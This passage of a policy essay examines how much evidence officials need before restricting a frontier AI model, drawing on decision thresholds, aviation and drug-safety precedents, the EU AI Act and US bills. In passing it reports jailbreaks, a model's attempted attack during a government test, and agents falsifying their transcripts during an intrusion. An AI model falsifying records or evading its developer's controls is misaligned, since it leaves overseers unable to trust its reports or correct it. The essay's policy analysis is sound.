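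Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, argued against the June order on the grounds that other tools had similar capabilities. His article, *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, cites a simulated cyberattack that GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three, and notes that Chinese companies released capable open models around the same time. He accepts that an export control can provide "friction and time" but denies that this amounts to safety. Ten attempts are too few to show that the two models are equally good, and extra time can prevent harm if defenders use it to fix software.

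Krikorian's figures on repairs support arguments both for and against a shutdown. Mythos Preview found 271 bugs that the Firefox team fixed in a single release, and defenders lose that help in a shutdown. But Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects by late May, and developers had patched only 97. Any attacker who found the unpatched flaws could still have used them, so keeping a similar tool from attackers for a few months might have been valuable.

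### When a test could settle the question

Officials can often learn more before they decide. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that the danger is real, and a one-day test would tell them for certain. A long shutdown still does 1 unit of harm if it is mistaken, and a missed danger does 9. A one-day shutdown does 0.2 units of harm if it is mistaken, because customers lose work immediately. Leaving a dangerous model available for one more day does 0.1 units, because attackers need time to make use of it.

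| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the model alone without testing | 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 |
| Shut it down without testing | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |
| Shut it down during the test | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| Leave it on during the test | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |

Testing first has a far smaller expected loss than deciding immediately, and it is best to leave the model on during the test. If attackers were already using the jailbreak, a day's delay might cause a loss of 3 instead of 0.1. The expected loss from leaving the model on would then be 0.9, and officials should shut it down during the test. An interim order therefore has its own threshold, 67% in the first case and about 6% in the second, and does not always require less certainty than a permanent one.

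Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, describe how two presidents decided whether to act on uncertain intelligence. In autumn 2010, US officials thought Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. President Obama asked for more information. By spring 2011 officials had run out of feasible ways to get it, and their estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there still ranged at least from 60% to 95%. Waiting longer would only have given the occupants more time to leave, so Obama ordered a raid. In 2007 analysts had been more certain that Syria was building a military nuclear reactor, but they believed Syria was years from producing material for a weapon. President Bush could keep gathering information at little risk and decided not to attack.

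Suppose a test detects 90% of dangerous models but also raises the alarm for 10% of harmless ones, and officials will restrict a model if they put the chance that it is dangerous above 10%. The test can change their decision only if their initial estimate is between about 1% and 50%. Below that range, even an alarm would not raise the estimate above 10%, and above it, even a reassuring result would not lower the estimate below 10%. Pauker and Kassirer derived these two limits for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The limits depend on the test's accuracy, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains. If the test detected only 70% of dangerous models and raised the alarm for 30% of harmless ones, the range would shrink to about 5% to 21%.

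A test that produces a score can be useful over a wider range of initial suspicion than one that produces only a pass or fail. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating a scored test as pass or fail leads to too little testing. Officials who strongly suspect a model is dangerous might not be reassured if a jailbreak worked in 5% of attempts, but they might be if it never worked in 3,000 attempts.

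### Where the rule can go wrong

People will disagree about how bad each mistake is. Even in medicine, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how best to determine the threshold. An industry ministry might think the two mistakes equally bad and set the threshold at 50%, while a security agency might think a missed danger 99 times as bad and set it at 1%. If both thought a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, only the agency would restrict it. The formula does not resolve this disagreement, but it shows that another test of the model might not resolve it either. Unlike a patient weighing their own side effects against their own illness, a government has to weigh losses to a model's users against harm to other people, so it should publish how bad it assumed each mistake to be.

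Very large losses can outweigh every other consideration. If a missed danger is a million times as bad as a mistaken restriction, the threshold for acting is about one in a million, and nobody could show that a capable model was safer than that. Officials would also have to consider that a restriction might itself lead to disaster, for example by depriving defenders of the model that would have found a critical flaw. The rule is still useful when there is evidence for a 1% chance of catastrophe, but it is little use when officials cannot tell a chance of one in a million from one in ten thousand.

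Officials who already want to act can also inflate their estimates. An official who believes a model has a 4% chance of being dangerous can report 12% to pass a 10% threshold, or can lower the threshold to about 3% by rating the harm of missing a dangerous model at 30 times the harm of a needless restriction instead of 9 times. Later results would rarely expose this, because among 20 restricted models, about two would be dangerous if the true probability were 10% and about one if it were 4%. It would be safer to have testers estimate the probability before they know what ministers want, and to have different people estimate the harms.

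If officials act on a 10% probability that a model is dangerous, they should state that probability. If they announced that the model "is dangerous" in every such case, they would be wrong nine times out of ten.

### Precaution and false alarms

The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for acting on weak evidence. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The word "cost-effective" means officials must still consider what a measure costs.

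Schauer and Zeckhauser (1996), in *On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions*, argue that the required confidence depends on how bad each kind of error is. If convicting an innocent person is 19 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should be 95% sure. If acquitting the guilty person is instead 19 times as bad, a probability of about 6% is more than enough. They apply this to a teaching applicant who may have sexually harassed students. If the school has other good candidates and can reject this one privately, it should do so even if the probability of harassment is small.

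They are more cautious about public decisions, because a public accusation can damage someone's reputation well beyond the job in question. People who see officials openly using low thresholds of evidence may also start acting on rumours. By the same reasoning, a government needs less evidence to ask a developer privately for a patch than to announce that the developer's model threatens national security.

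The kind of evidence also matters to Schauer and Zeckhauser. Suppose the school knows only that the applicant shares a name with a convicted child molester, and that 17 teachers in the country have that name. The probability is still about 6%, but they think people might reasonably hesitate, because if the applicant is a different person, he has done nothing even slightly wrong. For an AI model, the equivalent would be restricting it based only on how often similar models have had dangerous jailbreaks. Friedman and Zeckhauser add that many people think governments should not cause harm without concrete evidence, even though standard decision theory treats a guess of 30% the same as a well-supported estimate of 30%.

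Critics of the June order worry about who can trigger a restriction. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks whether the government now has a kill switch for "every time a vulnerability surfaces, regardless of who makes the claim". It warns that rules that look arbitrary encourage people to game them. Kaplow's analysis supports part of this concern, because the threshold affects which cases reach officials. Suppose officials receive ten reports a year under a strict standard, three of them correct. A looser standard might attract 100, five of them correct and many from developers' rivals. The chance that a report is correct would fall from 30% to 5%, and officials who kept assuming 30% would restrict many harmless models. With a low threshold, developers might also hold back useful models for fear of a mistaken order.

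Critics are right that rivals may complain about a model whether or not it is dangerous, but raising the threshold for action is a poor response. Such a complaint provides almost no evidence, so it should barely change the estimated probability of danger. Officials can require the prompts and settings that others need to repeat a test, and still act on a 10% probability when the results support it.

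### Acting first and proving later

On 4 November 2025 a UPS cargo plane, an MD-11, crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, after its left engine came off during take-off. UPS and FedEx had already grounded their MD-11s when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded all MD-11s on 8 November (Duster, 2025, *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded*). Investigators did not yet know why the engine had come off. On 14 November the FAA extended the order to related models with similar engine mountings. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), the order covered 167 American planes and was an "interim action". The order was already in force during the public comment period, which ran until January.

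A draft of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual* requires officials to find, before issuing a directive, that an unsafe condition exists in one product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. They may issue an emergency directive only if the risk to flight is immediate and normal publication would take too long. They must then explain the urgency and publish the directive within 30 days. They generally may add a long-term requirement to an emergency directive only if that requirement is urgent too. If an outside company influences the directive by telephone, officials must disclose what it told them. Under a similar rule, Andy Jassy's call to Scott Bessent about Fable 5 would have left a public record.

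The crash was strong evidence that one plane had failed, but the FAA had to judge whether others would. By contrast, every copy of a given version of an AI model has the same weakness, but officials may not know whether that weakness is serious.

The FAA must publish the order within 30 days, but it doesn't have to prove by then that the order was right. The planes stayed grounded for about six months, until the agency approved a repair that involved replacing a structural part, as FreightWaves' *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* reports. FedEx had said the grounding could cost it up to $175 million, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations* (2026). Six months may be a reasonable time to find out why an engine fell off, but an AI model could be obsolete by then.

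Under American law, the Food and Drug Administration can order a medical device maker to stop distributing a device immediately if there is a "reasonable probability" that it would cause serious harm or death. The agency must offer a hearing within ten days, and it can extend the order to a recall only after doing so. For food, the hearing must take place within two days. Drug companies usually recall their products voluntarily, but the health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug is an "imminent hazard", and must then offer a prompt hearing.

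### Rasser's 72 hours and 30 days

Rasser (2026) proposes a similar procedure for AI in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Martijn Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, wants Congress to create an independent agency with CAISI as its technical core. If a threat were credible and urgent, the agency would spend 72 hours checking the specific claim. It could then issue a temporary order, have the claim independently validated, and publish or file a written determination within 30 days. The government would have the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline.

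The remedy would depend on what the agency found:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | Patch and monitoring |
| Moderate uplift | Conditions on use, narrower access and more logging |
| High-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required repairs |
| Acute national security threat | Emergency order, classified review and escalation to other agencies |

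For a narrow jailbreak like the one Amazon reported, the agency would first get the prompts and the exact version of the model. It could run ten requests on that model and eight others, ten times each, or 900 runs in all. If each took an hour and 50 ran at once, they would finish in 18 hours. Testers would then have two days to check the answers. If the other models performed as well as the jailbroken one, a patch and monitoring would be enough. A narrow jailbreak that unlocked one very dangerous ability would belong in both the first and third rows, so the agency should base the remedy on the uplift.

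A universal jailbreak may be easier to assess in 72 hours. If the agency had already tested the model with its safeguards off, testers would have to confirm how broadly the jailbreak works but would not have to measure each dangerous ability again, because the jailbreak would give users roughly the model the agency had tested. A confirmed universal jailbreak could justify temporary restrictions or an emergency order for a model as capable as Mythos 5, though a patch might still be enough for a model weaker than the free alternatives.

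Rasser defends the 72-hour deadline on similar grounds. He describes the check as triage of a single claim, which testers would compare with results they already had. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five leading developers, including Anthropic. But he says it has only about 30 staff and cannot do this job with its present resources. If testers had no earlier results to compare with, 72 hours would often be too short.

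Three days are probably enough to find out whether a reported jailbreak works and whether other models give the same answers, but not to show that nobody could take the technique further or to measure how much a model helps novices in a laboratory. Measuring that help took eight weeks in the trial by Hong and colleagues. If the check is inconclusive, officials still have to weigh the harm of shutting the model down for another day against the risk of leaving it available.

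Rasser puts the temporary order after the 72-hour check, which could be too late if attackers are already using the jailbreak. In that case officials should be able to restrict the model first and run the check while the order is in force. His 30-day limit is also too long for a claim that testers can check in three days. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under his deadline they could have begun and ended without any written determination. A ten-day limit, like the one for medical devices, would suit most jailbreaks better. Congress would also need to stop officials from letting an order lapse and then reissuing it on the same evidence.

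## Laws and bills that govern findings about AI models

Rasser's deadlines would require a new law in the United States. The European Union already has a law that lets officials have a model recalled, and members of Congress have proposed several bills. The most detailed American procedure is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists that version as pending in committee, and Trahan has since proposed a revised one. The table compares the July version and the EU AI Act with the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

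| Question | June 2026 order | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding? | Commerce Department | European Commission, through its AI Office | Secretary of Commerce |
| On what evidence? | Officials have published none | The developer's documents and the AI Office's own tests | A technical assessment, if Commerce has published relevant methods |
| To what standard? | None stated | "Serious and substantiated concern" for repairs, "necessary and appropriate" for a recall | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
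| With what written reasons? | A letter with no specific details, by Anthropic's account | The exact grounds | The facts and main reasons, for a final order |
| With what chance to answer first? | 90 minutes' warning by Anthropic's account, hours of talks by officials' | At least ten working days, unless the case is urgent | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the case is urgent |
| For how long? | Until further notice | No fixed limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 |
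| Subject to what appeal? | Only claims that Commerce broke the Constitution or exceeded its powers | EU courts | A hearing inside Commerce, then a federal court |

### The European Union's powers

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. A case can start with the Act's scientific panel, a group of up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI developers. The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons in the alert.

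That is a low standard, but an alert only gives the Commission a reason to investigate and does not restrict anybody. If the panel had received Amazon's report on Fable 5, it could have sent an alert without repeating the experiment. The Act does not require the panel to grade its sources or attach dissenting views to an alert, and it leaves the panel's procedures to a separate Commission regulation.

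The Commission can demand a developer's safety documents and fine it for incomplete or misleading answers. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code, and the AI Office can test the model or appoint outside experts to do so. Officials with these powers could have run Amazon's requests on the exact version of Fable 5 in dispute, even if Anthropic objected.

The standard for acting on the results is less clear. The Commission may request repairs if its tests have raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The next clause lets it request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, on the sole condition that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Act requires less evidence for a recall than for a repair. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU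 law requires officials to choose the mildest measure that will work.

A developer that refuses the Commission's request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, which give officials some leeway on complex technical questions. But in *Commission v Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, the EU's highest court held that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it can support the conclusion. If judges applied that test to a model, the Commission would have trouble defending a finding of uplift without comparing the model with others.

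The Act is weakest on how a restriction ends. It sets no date for a recall to end and no deadline for a new assessment. The Commission can also close a case by making a developer's promises legally binding. A bargain like the one that ended the June controls would then be part of a formal decision, but that decision might not settle whether the model had been dangerous.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unanswered letter

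President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the order against Fable 5. The executive order lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch if the developer agrees. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the administration announced in August that it had finished the framework for these reviews, but did not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly seen a draft and sent edits, so they would have known more about the standards than their customers or most of Congress did.

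A review before launch also does not determine what happens when someone finds a problem later. Government testers examined Fable 5 before its release, but the Commerce Department restricted it three days afterwards.

On 3 August five Democratic senators sent the administration nine questions about its process. The letter, published by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026), is a good list of what the government had left unsettled. The senators wanted to know:

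- what standards officials use to decide that a model is a security risk, and which agencies decide
- whether outside experts can take part in testing
- how a company can see the case against it, submit technical evidence and appeal
- how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from a flaw the developer can repair, or from a capability that makes the risk unacceptable
- what would lead officials to narrow or lift a restriction
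- how officials record changes they ask a developer to make, especially when they have mentioned a penalty

A government can restrict a model without making any finding. On 26 June OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. OpenAI may have agreed with the officials' concerns, or it may have been influenced by what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. If a company yields to officials in a conversation, a court has no order to review and Congress may have no document to request.

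The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a secret annex if necessary. No reply appears to have become public.

A White House body called the SI Force also gave developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The paper describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. Auditors could supply the independent test results that were missing in June, but hiring them does not determine which results would justify a restriction.

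### What "imminent catastrophic risk" means

The July FRONTIER Act would replace informal pressure with a written procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, or restrict who uses it and how, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that phrase in several steps, which are less strict than the phrase suggests.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Because those words describe the risk rather than the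 harm, officials could argue that a model poses a present risk of an attack that may be years away.

The bill does not define "material". One official could apply it to a 1% chance of disaster while another required 30%, and both could claim to be following the law. Under the single-incident rule, if criminals used a model for 1,000 attacks that each did $5 million of damage, no attack would come near the threshold, even though the total would be $5 billion.

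The bill is also ambiguous about whether a model's help with a weapon counts if other AI models already offer the same help. Help counts only if it is "not publicly available". Anthropic could have cited this in June, since it reported that other public models found the same flaws as Fable 5. But a separate exemption for public information applies only if the information is available "from a source other than a foundation model", a term that covers general-purpose AI models. Commerce could have replied that Congress did not want comparisons with other AI models to excuse a developer.

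Each reading has some support in the text, and the choice between them could decide a case. Commerce's reading would let officials shut down one model while its competitors kept giving the same help. Congress could remove the ambiguity by stating whether other AI models count as public sources.

### How the July procedure would work

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination and without a technical assessment. He would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If he thought the risk was too imminent, he would have to explain why in writing. The order would have to describe the source of the risk with "reasonable particularity" and state the conditions for lifting the order. According to Anthropic and Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letters in June did neither.

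The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from that request to hold it and decide. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer. At the hearing, Commerce would have to hand over all the information it had relied on. This requirement has no exception for classified evidence, so it goes further than the *Ralls* ruling, although officials would probably argue that other secrecy laws still applied.

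Commerce would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase either, but federal contracting rules use it as the standard for suspending companies suspected of wrongdoing. There it means enough information to support a "reasonable belief", which is close to probable cause and weaker than "more likely than not". That standard is sensible for a short emergency order but harder to justify for a restriction that officials can keep renewing. The bill sets no higher standard for final orders.

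A final order would need a written finding with its factual basis. If Commerce had published test methods relevant to the finding, the order would also need a technical assessment that applied them. This would give Commerce a reason not to publish test methods, because without them it could issue a final order without an assessment. Congress could fix this by requiring an assessment for every final order.

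The bill would create an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary would have to consult but could overrule without recording or answering the disagreement. A developer would therefore have no right to know whether the Under Secretary had thought the evidence too weak.

An order would by default also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. This would stop a company from avoiding the order by copying the model under another name. But a smaller model trained this way may not have the dangerous capability, and nobody would have to test it before the order applied.

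Other parts of the bill are strong. The Secretary could not reissue a lapsed provisional order unless the facts had materially changed. A final order would end after 90 days unless there was a new finding based on current facts, which suits a field where a comparison between models can be out of date within months. A federal court could also strike down a final order as arbitrary or capricious, a challenge that export law does not allow.

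The bill would still have done little for Anthropic in June. Commerce could have issued a provisional order on 12 June and sent Congress a copy, with its preliminary reasons, by the 15th. Even if Anthropic had asked for a hearing at once, officials could have waited until 12 July to decide, when the controls had already ended on 30 June. Courts could review a provisional order before a final one only on constitutional grounds, and Commerce would have to publish only final orders. Commerce might never have shown Anthropic its evidence or made its reasons public. Requiring Commerce to give the developer its technical evidence within a day or two of the order, instead of at the hearing, would help.

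According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would not apply to restrictions imposed for other reasons. Lutnick's June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a future Secretary could claim that such an order had a different basis and still belonged under export law. A judge would then have to decide the real reason for the order.

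### The proposals of late 2026

Three newer proposals were before Congress in early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft released on 2 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that all three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

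| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What must a developer meet before release? | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Who supports it? | Democrats, with no formal Republican co-leader | A Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |

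Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need permission to release a new model, so officials would not have to prove that the model was dangerous to keep it off the market. This requirement would give the developer a strong reason to produce evidence early, but it would help less after release. If somebody finds a jailbreak in an approved model with millions of users, officials would have to decide how much evidence justifies withdrawing the approval, and the earlier review may not have covered that technique.

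Rep. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says its emergency power is for stopping models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). "Immediate danger" seems to require more than the "present or impending" risk in the July FRONTIER Act, though much would depend on how the law defined it. The sponsors also promise due process.

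Government evaluators inside a company could provide excellent evidence, because they would know which version they had tested and could watch how it changed. But Hashim and colleagues point out that the bill's emergency power would start almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months, which they say is too slow for the pace of AI. The delay would also mean that for more than a year the Secretary could halt models without most of the new system for producing evidence. Bringing in the evaluators before the emergency power starts, or at the same time, would solve both problems.

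The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Because this would be a general rule, it would not require a finding that a particular model was dangerous, but it would require measuring the growth in capabilities. The recalculation of METR's time horizons suggests that testers can estimate a trend across many models with more certainty than the capability level of any one model, but a limit on a single company's next model would rely on a much shorter trend.

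A July bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators from both parties were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those blocks in federal court. They were still discussing how much power the government should have and who would run the tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relayed a Reuters report.

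### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Its harm threshold is similar in size to the one in the July FRONTIER Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the threshold is a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

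The main difference is that a federal judge, rather than Commerce, would decide whether to block a model. Commerce would have to petition the court and make a detailed case, whereas in June it needed only a letter. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this would make it very hard to stop a dangerous model, and arguably harder than it is today.

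Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft would require the judge to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Omitting that second harm amounts to setting *M* to zero in the formula *p* > *R* ÷ (*R* + *M*), which raises the threshold to 100%. A judge who had just found an imminent risk of 50 deaths would be unlikely to ignore those deaths, but a developer's lawyers could argue that Congress had listed the harms that mattered and left that one out.

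After the June order and the Pentagon's label, Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high threshold. That is a reason to be suspicious of the draft, though parts of it may still be sound. A judge who did not have to defer to Commerce could insist on seeing a comparison with other models. The requirement to go to court first is harder to defend, because officials would have to prepare a detailed case before they could stop an attack already under way. A law could instead let Commerce restrict a model for a few days on its own authority, then require it to persuade a judge who owes it no deference.

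The draft also does little to ensure the quality of evidence. Evaluators would register with Commerce but could certify themselves, and the department could not set standards for them. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Even under the payment rule, an auditor's future income can depend on whether the developer hires it again. The July FRONTIER Act would instead require Commerce to license evaluators and check their independence, and would let it order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier result.

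An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). According to Hashim, it firmly committed only to revising the language overriding state laws, which Anthropic's head of federal affairs called "not precise enough". He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other issues, so it is unclear whether the court procedure will change.

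### State reports as evidence

A federal official could use evidence collected under state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws passed by California, New York and Illinois on safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models. In California, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours. Developers usually write these reports themselves, and an agency does not find a model dangerous merely by receiving one.

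The definition of an incident determines what officials hear about. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the California and New York definitions require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, but also cover models that use deception to evade their developer's controls. Mythos 5's attempted attack during the British test caused no real-world harm, so it might not have qualified. The Hugging Face intrusion might have qualified, because some agents falsified their transcripts. The July FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control over a model, whether or not it hurt anybody.

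Amazon's jailbreak probably would not have counted as an incident under any of these definitions, because nobody had stolen the model's weights, lost control of the model or suffered harm. Officials who want early warning of jailbreaks therefore need a separate requirement that they be reported, along with the prompts, the model version and any comparison with other models.

California can pass incident reports to the federal government but does not have to. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new reporting duties on developers, whereas the three December proposals leave stronger state laws in place. Under those proposals, if California shared its reports, federal officials could compare what a developer told the state with what it told them.
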